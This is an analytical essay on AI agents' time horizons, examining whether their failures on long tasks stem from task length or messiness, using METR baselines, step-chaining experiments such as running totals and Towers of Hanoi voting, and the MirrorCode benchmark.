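In RE-Bench, by contrast, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, and the average score of those who worked seven to nine hours became the threshold for success. A messy RE-Bench problem therefore can't have a longer human time than a tidy one. Messiness would instead lower people's scores, and so lower the threshold for agents.

Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On tasks in general, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to set up port forwarding. An agent reads instructions in seconds and rarely needs to look up a command. If this overhead varies from task to task, it makes some short tasks take people longer without making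 them harder for an agent, which may help explain why difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. An identical overhead on every task would instead make difficulty rise more steeply with time, because it would put short tasks closer together on the time scale.

Many tasks have no usable human timing. METR typically collected about four attempts per task in the 228-task suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, but it used an expert's estimate for about 66 tasks (29%). The original paper used estimates for 21 of 169 tasks. The estimates are concentrated among the long tasks. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, said about five of the 30 longest tasks were timed, and was surprised that critics didn't make more of this. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the shortage of measured times is one reason not to take Opus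 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

An expert estimating a task's length has to imagine the wrong turns a timed person would take, so the estimate may account for less of the task's messiness than a measured time would.

### Contractors and maintainers

How much of a task's messiness the human time includes also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories and split one of the issues in two, making six jobs. The maintainers, who knew the code, had already fixed the issues. METR then gave four of the jobs to outside contractors and all six to three AI models. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for a solution that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could merge unchanged.

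| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Smaller half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Reweight runs in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models scored about as well as the contractors' times predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times predict. With a slope of 0.6 and the horizons METR had measured for these models, the maintainers' times predict average success of 80% for o1, 76% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for GPT-4o. The contractors' times predict 33%, 28% and 13%. The actual average scores were 43%, 36% and 9%.

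The experiment is small, and its scores include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates. One contractor's solution earned only 0.25, which METR wouldn't normally count as a success. The contractors and models also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data files), while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. The agreement between contractors' times and models' scores may therefore be partly a coincidence.

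The experiment shows that a task's length depends on who is timed. If length is measured by the maintainers' time, the models' failure to add comments to ten files must be due to something other than length, such as messiness, whereas the contractor's time is long enough to explain it. The choice of whom to time therefore determines how much of the missing context counts as length and how much as messiness. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task in its suite as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Its tasks need little context, so this choice matters much less for them than it would for tasks inside a large existing project.

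Including the time spent getting to know the code can change the slope of agent success against task length, as well as its level. SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors try four issues marked as under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, while METR's conversion of the annotation gives 3.9. On two issues marked as one to four hours, the contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the 120 that the annotation implies.

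The two groups are nearly five doublings apart in the annotators' times and two apart in the contractors'. The same fall in success would therefore be about two and a half times as steep on the contractors' scale. The comparison covers only six issues, but it suggests that unfamiliarity with the code adds a large fixed amount of time to short tasks and matters less on long ones, where a newcomer has time to learn it.

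### Failed attempts and uncertain times

METR's human times include the delays that messiness causes for people who finish a task, but not the attempts of people who quit because of it. METR leaves out all failed attempts, which makes difficult tasks look shorter. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and two others give up after five, METR records two hours, the geometric mean of the successful times. Counting each failure as at least five hours would raise that to at least about 3.2 hours. Kwa and colleagues warned that the bias is largest for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

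METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, includes the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons. The reanalysis allows for failed attempts, times based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody completed.

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
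| Including uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals on horizons widen by 14% |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling times move by less than 10% |

If failed attempts counted, a two-hour horizon would become roughly two and a half to three hours. The doubling time hardly changes, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor. METR's January note likewise reports that adding random noise to the human times made little difference to the trend. The 14% also gives some idea of what earlier analyses left out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* warns that its own intervals are too narrow because it treats human times as known.

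ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to do so. The worry is reasonable, since Kwa and colleagues tried to match people to suitable tasks and acknowledged that their skills varied a lot. Suppose horizons rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is one doubling every four months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks. Measured in the slower group's time, horizons would have risen from one hour to 16, which is one doubling every three months. An error like this changes the doubling time because it grows with task length. It would also make the success curve look steeper than it is, because the measured times for hard and easy tasks would be too close together.

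### What random error does to both estimates

Random errors in human time weaken the apparent effect of length and can strengthen the apparent effect of messiness. To see how, take the earlier model in which a task's failure score is F = aL + bM + noise, and the correlation between length and messiness is r. Now suppose that researchers don't observe the true length, L, but a measured length, L + e, where e is a random error with variance s². The true lengths have a variance of 1. Fitting F to measured length alone gives a slope of

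(a + br)/(1 + s²)

so the error shrinks the slope, which statisticians call attenuation. Fitting measured length and messiness together gives

slope for length = a(1 − r²)/(1 − r² + s²)

slope for messiness = b + a·r·s²/(1 − r² + s²)

Errors in measured time shrink the slope for length further and shift part of length's estimated effect to messiness. Messier tasks tend to be longer, so when a task's measured time is wrong, its messiness score serves as a second, indirect measure of its true length.

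The table shows what happens when only task length, not messiness, lowers agent success (a = 1, b = 0), with r = 0.6.

| Variance of the error, relative to true length | Slope for length, fitted alone | Slope for length, fitted with messiness | Slope for messiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One sixth | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| One half | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

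In the last row, messiness appears to matter almost as much as length, although it has no effect at all.

METR's March noise estimates give a rough idea of which row applies. The error variance is about one sixth if experts guessed the times of 29% of tasks, the other times each rest on two successful attempts, and true lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from two minutes to 16 hours. The problem is much worse if the comparison covers only long tasks, because most of their times are guesses and a fourfold error is as large as the difference between a four-hour task and a 16-hour one. For tasks between four and 30 hours, the error variance would probably exceed the true variance.

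The messiness scores add up yes-or-no judgements, some of them subjective, so they must contain errors too. These errors have the opposite effect, shrinking the slope for messiness and making some of its effect look like an effect of length. The net effect of both kinds of error is unknown. Durations that workers report from memory have the same weakness as METR's guessed ones.

Noisy human times would produce a negative slope in METR's messiness regression even if messiness had no effect, but the noise is probably too small to explain the whole result. METR found that messiness accounts for 25% of the variation that length leaves unexplained. If the correlation between length and messiness is 0.6, an error variance of one sixth would produce at most 5%, and an error as large as the true spread would produce at most 18%. If the correlation is 0.8, though, an error that large would be enough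 to explain METR's result.

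## Experiments that lengthen a task without changing its kind

The time people take to finish a task includes random error and part of the delay that messiness causes. Experimenters can avoid both problems by building the tasks themselves and measuring length in steps. They keep the instructions, the way success is checked and the kind of step the same at every length, so a fall in success must come from the extra steps or from something that grows with them, such as the amount of text a model has to process.

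These experiments can also show whether steps get less reliable as they accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, it completes 100 of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. This is Ord's half-life model with steps in place of minutes. If accuracy is 99% for the first 50 steps and 98% for the rest, success drops to about 22%. So a result well below 37% means later steps fail more often than earlier ones.

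A result above 37% is harder to interpret, because the model may have repaired some of its mistakes or the mistakes may cluster in certain runs. If per-step accuracy is 99.8% in half the runs and 98.2% in the other half, the average is still 99%, but 49% of runs finish without a mistake.

### A running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers lengthened the task only by adding turns. Because they chose each word and the dictionary stayed in view, the model had nothing to plan or remember from training.

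One experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the success rate of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would still have succeeded 86% of the time at turn 15. Larger models lasted longer, although most of the smaller ones did the first step just as well.

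Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. So for these models the failure rate rises during the task, which is worse than Ord's model predicts and the opposite of what Hamilton inferred from METR's data.

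Accuracy might fall because the growing conversation confuses the model, or because the model's own mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation before turn 100. With every earlier total corrected, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so the amount of text mattered for them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong totals instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell in large and small models alike, and it fell further as they inserted more. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

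The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before answering. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong totals as after a history of right ones, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

The researchers then gave models the whole list of words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each could add up at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning managed at most six words. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If its failure rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake every 9,750 steps. A model could in theory learn to add a list in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do that way. Reasoning again let models handle longer chains.

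Length alone therefore lowers success, even when the task is unambiguous and each step is easy. But some models start to fail after a few steps and others only after thousands.

### Do later steps fail more often?

Results from other experiments are less consistent on how accuracy changes within a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks of two to 32 steps. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate fitted better than a straight-line decline or a sudden collapse. Yet average per-step accuracy in the longer runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

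That drop is weaker evidence of drift than Sinha's, because Mittal found that models rarely recovered after their first error. If a step counts as wrong whenever it starts from a wrong value, accuracy will fall at later steps even if the chance of a new mistake stays the same, because more runs will already contain an error.

The clearest sign of a rising failure rate per step in Mittal's data comes from a task in which an agent follows a hidden chain of links. It has to inspect each link to find the next, so it can't plan the route. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at four steps, 67% of the time at eight and 27% at 16. If the failure rate per step were constant, a 67% success rate at eight steps would imply 82% at four and 45% at 16. The observed success rates are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on only 15 runs.

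Mittal also used the three other tasks to test whether the number of steps or the length of the text caused the decline. When each instruction arrived in its own turn, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 per doubling of the number of steps. They fell by almost the same amount, 0.40, when all the instructions were in one prompt, and by 0.69 when the conversation history was shortened. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text.

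Sinha and colleagues had found the opposite, that Gemma3-12B lasted longer when it could see only its most recent turns. The results may differ because a running total needs only the last value, and dropping the earlier ones also drops old mistakes. Mittal thinks that shortening the history in the other tasks also removed reasoning that the models still needed.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that, across 23,392 runs by ten models, average success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. If the failure rate stayed constant over a task, Qwen3 30B would succeed on 33% of the long tasks, which the paper treats as about four times as long as the short ones. It succeeded on 22%. The same calculation for the ten-model average predicts 34%, well below the actual 51%. Part of the gap arises because averaging over strong and weak models flattens the curve,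 as mixing good and bad runs does in the example above. The average therefore hides that some models, such as Qwen3 30B, do worse on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts.

### Chains of maths problems

*R-Horizon* (2025) lengthens tasks by linking existing problems, so that each answer supplies a number needed in the next problem. These numbers work out to the ones in the original problems, so each problem is as hard as before, but the model has to get all of them right. The table compares some of the results with the success rate expected if the failure rate were constant, which is the success rate on single problems raised to the power of the number of problems in the chain. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

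| Model and problems | Single problem | Problems in chain | Constant-rate prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

The predictions are rough because they treat every problem in a set as equally hard. Even so, one model roughly matched the constant-rate prediction on one set and did far worse than predicted on another. All four rows show results for reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't always prevent the decline.

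Some of the failures came from how the models managed a long response. They often stopped after answering only some of the problems, spent much of their reasoning on the first few, and seldom went back to check an earlier answer. When the experimenters listed the problems without links between them, R1-Qwen-7B did better, but still worse than the constant rate predicts. Both the links and the number of problems seem to matter.

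*R-Horizon* separates skill at single steps from the ability to sustain a chain by training one copy of R1-Qwen-7B on single problems and another on chains of four.

| Training data | Single MATH500 problem | Chain of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of four problems | 94.6% | 50.6% |

The two copies were about equally good at single problems, but the one trained on chains was six times as likely to complete a chain of eight. So the difficulty of the steps doesn't by itself determine how much success falls with length, and training can reduce the drop. The result also supports the argument that agents are weak at long tasks partly because developers can give them much more practice on short ones.

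### Long sequences of tool calls

Running totals and maths chains are far from what agents usually do. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a more realistic test from the API software company Postman, ran 19 models on simulated web services, with chains of up to 20 subtasks. The services, tools and grading rules stayed the same at every length. Average success fell from 93% on single subtasks to 74% on chains of 20, or to 61% if the average includes chains that no model completed.

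With a constant failure rate, multiplying the success rates of the individual subtasks predicts 41% success on chains of 20, but the models did 33 points better. Recovery from errors may explain some of the difference, but the design of the chains also explains much of it. An agent has to redo an earlier subtask only if the final one depends on it, which is rare. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 tool calls, so the chains are shorter in practice than their nominal length. In addition, 77% of the failed runs left the simulated system in the right state and went wrong only in reporting the answer, which an agent does once regardless of chain length.

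Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, removed that kind of shortcut. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, which turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The computation takes 196 tool calls in a fixed order. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call and put them in the right places. At 99% accuracy per call, the model would succeed about 14% of the time.

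Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 (62%) were correct, which implies about one fatal mistake in 400 calls. But Pai and Xian left out 71 runs that never produced one. Counting all of those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, but some were development runs that ended early for other reasons, so the true rate is somewhere between 20% and 62%.

The timing of the failures doesn't fit a constant chance of a mistake at every call. Nearly half of the 71 runs without an answer stopped within the first 24 calls. Of the runs that got past round 47 of 64, seven skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. Success also collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning between calls, although the model, the instructions and the number of steps were the same.

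Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Success for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 held up at first and then dropped sharply, almost at once on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. But the added steps required new decisions, and the joined tasks required agents to track several goals, so the experiment changed more than length.

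### Correcting errors and splitting the work

In all these experiments, a mistake usually made the whole task fail because nothing caught it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, added a way to catch mistakes and then made the task as long as their budget allowed. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier tests had found that reasoning models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed with more.

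Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose one move and saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept asking for the same move until one answer led every other by three votes, and it discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted because those were more often wrong. It completed every move without an error.

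If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this to a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required | Errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 37% | About 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | About 0 |
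| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | Over 99.99% | 99% |

In practice gpt-4.1-mini made fewer errors than that, so a lead of three was enough. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs only slightly more than ten times as much. This works only if the system votes after every step. If each call makes several moves before a vote, different calls' answers rarely match exactly, and the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

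Splitting the work also seems to have stopped accuracy from drifting. The error rate per move was about the same for larger and smaller stacks, because every call started with a short text that contained none of the earlier mistakes. Long context and earlier mistakes are the two sources of drift that Sinha and colleagues identified. They also tried voting, but it helped Gemma3-12B only slightly. One likely reason is that all the votes came from a model reading the same long conversation, so they would tend to be wrong together.

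Voting fails when a model keeps making the same error. Meyerson and colleagues found a few moves that the model got wrong unusually often, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If a model gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring an answer to lead by three votes cuts its success to 23%. On METR's tasks, repeated runs by one AI usually all succeed or all fail, so many of those failures are probably repeated errors that more attempts wouldn't fix.

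The method also needs someone to divide the task into steps. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and they describe finding a strategy as a separate problem that they hadn't solved. The puzzle suits their method because the current position contains everything the next call needs. In debugging a complex system, METR's example of a proper long task, it would be much harder to fit that information into a short note.

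### Do steps stand for hours of work?

One objection to the addition experiments is that an agent in ordinary use would write a short program instead of doing six hours of additions by hand, turning thousands of steps into one. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) show how often that happens in practice in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* They distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in order because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. To estimate depth, they told agents how many turns they had and found the smallest limit at which any of them succeeded.

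The analysis covered 734 command-line tasks from six collections. Of the solved tasks that AI systems had generated, 94% took no more than three turns, although the builders of two of the collections had reported averages of about 12 and 16. Human-made tasks were harder than average only when they combined a lot of work with a lot of depth. After controlling for depth, the number of turns an agent takes when it has no limit didn't predict success.

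Counting the agent's own steps is also a flawed way to measure task length, because failure lengthens a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated errors can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. Success would then fall as the step count rose, even if length did no harm. Researchers can avoid this by measuring length by a reference solution, as *InteractiveWorld* (2026) does for 120 tasks in six families. Success was still lower on the longer tasks within a family, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and *InteractiveWorld* doesn't claim that length caused the failures.

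Huang and colleagues also built 105 tasks with both work and depth, most of them in six segments that an agent completes one after another on the same system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all six segments in 47% of runs, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open model, in 16%. Their average pass rates per segment were 88% and 74%, but these averages are not evidence of a constant failure rate, because the researchers calculated them so that raising them to the sixth power gives the final success rates. The tasks show that current models' success still falls substantially over a few dependent stages of realistic work. ExeWorldBench (2026), a test of building 3D scenes in code, gives a similar but less controlled result. In some set-ups, scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fell to about a fifth of their short-task level at 13 stages, while scores for GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software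 declined much less.

By a rough estimate, the simplest kind of length could explain only part of GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks. If a person needs ten seconds to look up a number and add it to a total, the 2,176 steps that GPT-5 completed 80% of the time would take that person about six hours. At the same error rate per step, GPT-5 would succeed about 92% of the time on a chain of additions that takes a person two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded about half the time on METR's tasks of that length. If a person needed only five seconds per step, GPT-5's estimated success rate on the additions would still be 85%.

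If accumulated errors alone brought GPT-5's success down to 50%, it would have to fail about one ten-second step in 1,200, eight times as often as it did when adding. It may well fail that often in real software work, where steps involve choosing a command or interpreting an error message. If so, the kind of step accounts for most of the difference between the two results, and the number of steps accounts for the rest.

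## Long tasks with exact checks and short tasks that need judgement

Tasks more realistic than adding numbers to a running total can also separate length from messiness, though less neatly. Some would take an engineer weeks but have a precise goal and an exact test, while others are much shorter but need a person to judge the result. The clearest examples of long, clean tasks are in MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, which also helped fund it.

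### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In each MirrorCode task, an agent rewrites an existing program from scratch, without internet access or the source code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, cryptography and interpreters (programs that run code written in another language). The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program. It can run the copy on any input to check what the program should do in odd cases.

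Epoch AI runs hundreds or thousands of test cases on each program, and the output must match the original program's exactly. A task counts as solved only if every case passes. Agents can run about two-thirds of the cases as often as they want while they work. The rest stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a list of expected answers.

Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and used $251 of computing. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 test cases, failing one for a rarely used command that edits dates. Under MirrorCode's rule, that meant it didn't solve the task, though most customers would have accepted the program.

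When MirrorCode launched in mid-2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate across the benchmark, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed the most complex programs. The MirrorCode team, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

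These results are much better than METR's success curve predicts. On METR's suite, the slightly older Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6 and 40-hour weeks, an agent with that horizon would succeed on 16% of two-week tasks and 3% of 17-week tasks. If Opus 4.7's horizon were twice as long, the figures would be 26% and 5%. One near-perfect result on gotree could therefore be luck, but 56% across the whole benchmark is harder to explain that way, even though some of the programs are small.

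The comparison depends on human times that nobody measured. The range for gotree spans about three doublings, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives only "weeks to months" for the hardest programs. Some of this work may also be easy to divide. An agent has to design the structure of the whole program, but after that, several engineers could probably divide gotree's 40 commands among themselves. By METR's definition of task length, the task would then be shorter than the total hours suggest.

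### Why agents do well on MirrorCode

METR has suggested two possible reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own suite. MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that the agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already be training models on similar tasks.

A comparison with "blackbox", the hidden-function task that agents found unusually hard for its length, supports the argument about checking. Probing takes a lot of effort in "blackbox", while in MirrorCode the agent can probe the original freely within a very large budget. MirrorCode would earn a point for information seeking on METR's messiness scale, so not knowing the answer at the start seems to do little harm when the agent can easily find it out. The two tasks also differ in other ways, though, since MirrorCode comes with documentation and its programs do familiar things.

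There is less direct evidence about training. Reproducing programs suits reinforcement learning very well because any existing program can serve as both the task and the standard for checking the result. *ProgramGym* (2026) is about building training environments for agents that do this, so developers can train on such tasks in bulk. But it appeared in October, months after Opus 4.7's results, and doesn't show what Anthropic trained that model on.

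Models may also remember the programs, which are open source and probably appeared in their training data. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did show signs of it. It concluded that memorisation didn't dominate the results but couldn't rule out that it helped.

The benchmarks also differ in how much they let agents spend. According to Epoch AI, many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 a task, even when the work would take a person weeks. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without help. Under a fixed spending limit, agents are more likely to run out of money on long tasks, so a benchmark with a tight limit would show success falling more steeply with length than the agents' skill warrants. METR checks whether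 each model had enough budget, which should reduce this problem in its suite.

### Success still falls inside MirrorCode

All 25 programs come with the same kind of brief and the same kind of test, so messiness is about as constant as it can be in a realistic benchmark. Yet agents rebuild the small programs and fail on the most complex ones. This suggests that vague goals and missing feedback are not the only reasons agents fail at long tasks, and that size matters too.

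Part of the fall comes from the rule that every test must pass. Suppose an agent fixes every failure it can see and passes each hidden case 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. A program with 200 cases has about 68 hidden ones, and the agent would pass them all 93% of the time. With 2,000 cases, about 680 would be hidden, and it would pass them all only 51% of the time. This applies Ord's constant failure rate to the part of the work that the agent can't check. Real errors cluster, so the true effect is probably smaller.

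The rest of the fall in success could be due to difficulty. An interpreter is both bigger than a calendar utility and harder to design, and MirrorCode has no pair of programs that differ only in size. Its results are therefore evidence against messiness as the only cause, but they can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

Outside benchmarks, Cotra mentions agents writing a web browser and a C compiler and porting a giant game, all of which would take people many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than you would expect from a naive reading of the agents' time horizons. A game is convenient to port because, as with a MirrorCode program, the original shows exactly what the copy should do. But these are well-known successes, and there is no count of similar projects that failed.

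### METR's judgement tasks

METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added short tasks that need judgement. Its title describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that progress on checkable work continued along an exponential trend, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

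In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports both findings without reconciling them. A design may meet METR's bar and still not be worth running, or the harsher verdict may cover older models. Either way, models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so newer models have improved.

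Newsroom America doesn't report how long either test takes people, so we can't yet count either as a short messy task. Scoring one argument could plausibly take a philosopher ten minutes or an hour. Designing an evaluation that a METR researcher would want to use is more likely to take days. If it does, length alone could explain a failure, so the evaluation test is weak evidence on whether judgement or length is the problem. The philosophy test could be better evidence if the arguments are short.

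Even that test is imperfect, because a philosophical argument can be graded only against other people's opinions. If the reference scores came from people with similar training, a model could fall short of the human raters partly because of a difference in taste. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Requests from employees

Better evidence about short messy work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, which Newsroom America describes as easier and more verifiable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores. The extrapolation gave the best models in September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate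 (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

Naam takes this as proof that the well-known charts are badly misleading. The ratio of 133 exaggerates the gap, because its larger number is an extrapolation far beyond the range where METR considers its suite reliable. METR's measured 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That is still a big difference, since Opus 4.6 was many months old by September.

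The choice of 80% matters too. Suppose some share of employees' requests fail whatever their length, because the agent lacks context or the task is impossible. (Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his essay.) The table shows the effect on an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.6.

| Share of otherwise successful runs that fail at every length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
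|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 10% | 6 hours 11 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 15% | 5 hours 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 30% | 2 hours 47 minutes | None |

If about one run in seven fails for reasons unrelated to length, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of five and the 50% horizon by only a third. If 30% of runs fail this way, no task is short enough for the agent to succeed 80% of the time. An agent with an 80% horizon of a few minutes can therefore still often complete half a day's work. This pattern also roughly fits the messiness view, because a vague or impossible request defeats the agent even when there is little to do.

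Greenblatt's guess that horizons are two or three times shorter on ordinary company tasks than on METR's suite was for a 50% success rate, so he and Naam may disagree less than the numbers 3 and 133 suggest.

### The same code under two checks

The comparisons so far are between different groups of tasks, but METR has also compared different ways of scoring the same work. In follow-up research to its 2025 paper, METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when the scoring is holistic, covering everything a user would care about and not only whether the code passes automated tests.

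In METR's later study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 70% of issues would get about 35% of its changes merged.

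Neither length nor the agent's effort can explain that difference, since the code is the same in both cases. Messiness could explain it, but so could the maintainer's standard, which is stricter than the test suite's and so makes the task bigger. A person would also need longer to satisfy the maintainer than to pass the tests, and METR's human times for software issues don't always include that extra work.

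To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a fix takes 30 minutes and bringing it up to the project's standards takes another 15. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on the 30-minute job would succeed 41% of the time on the 45-minute one. For length alone to cut its success from 50% to 25%, the job would have to become about 3.6 times as long. Tidying up seems unlikely to add that much time, but learning how the project does things could add that much for a newcomer, as the contractors who worked on METR's own repository were.

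The missing conventions count as messiness if only the maintainers know them, because the task was then underspecified and an outsider would have failed too. If an agent could have learned them by reading the surrounding code, it did incomplete work on a clear task. The rejections probably include both kinds.

An exact check can be harder to pass than human review. Opus 4.7's version of gotree failed MirrorCode's exact check because of one obscure command, though a person using the program might never have noticed the error. An automatic check covers only what someone managed to include in it, which can be more or less than users need.

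### What differs in each comparison

None of these cases changes length or messiness on its own.

| Comparison | Meant to isolate | Also differs |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large MirrorCode programs | Length | Kind of program, number of tests |
| MirrorCode and METR's suite | Clear goals and cheap checks | Spending, practice in training, remembered code, guessed human times |
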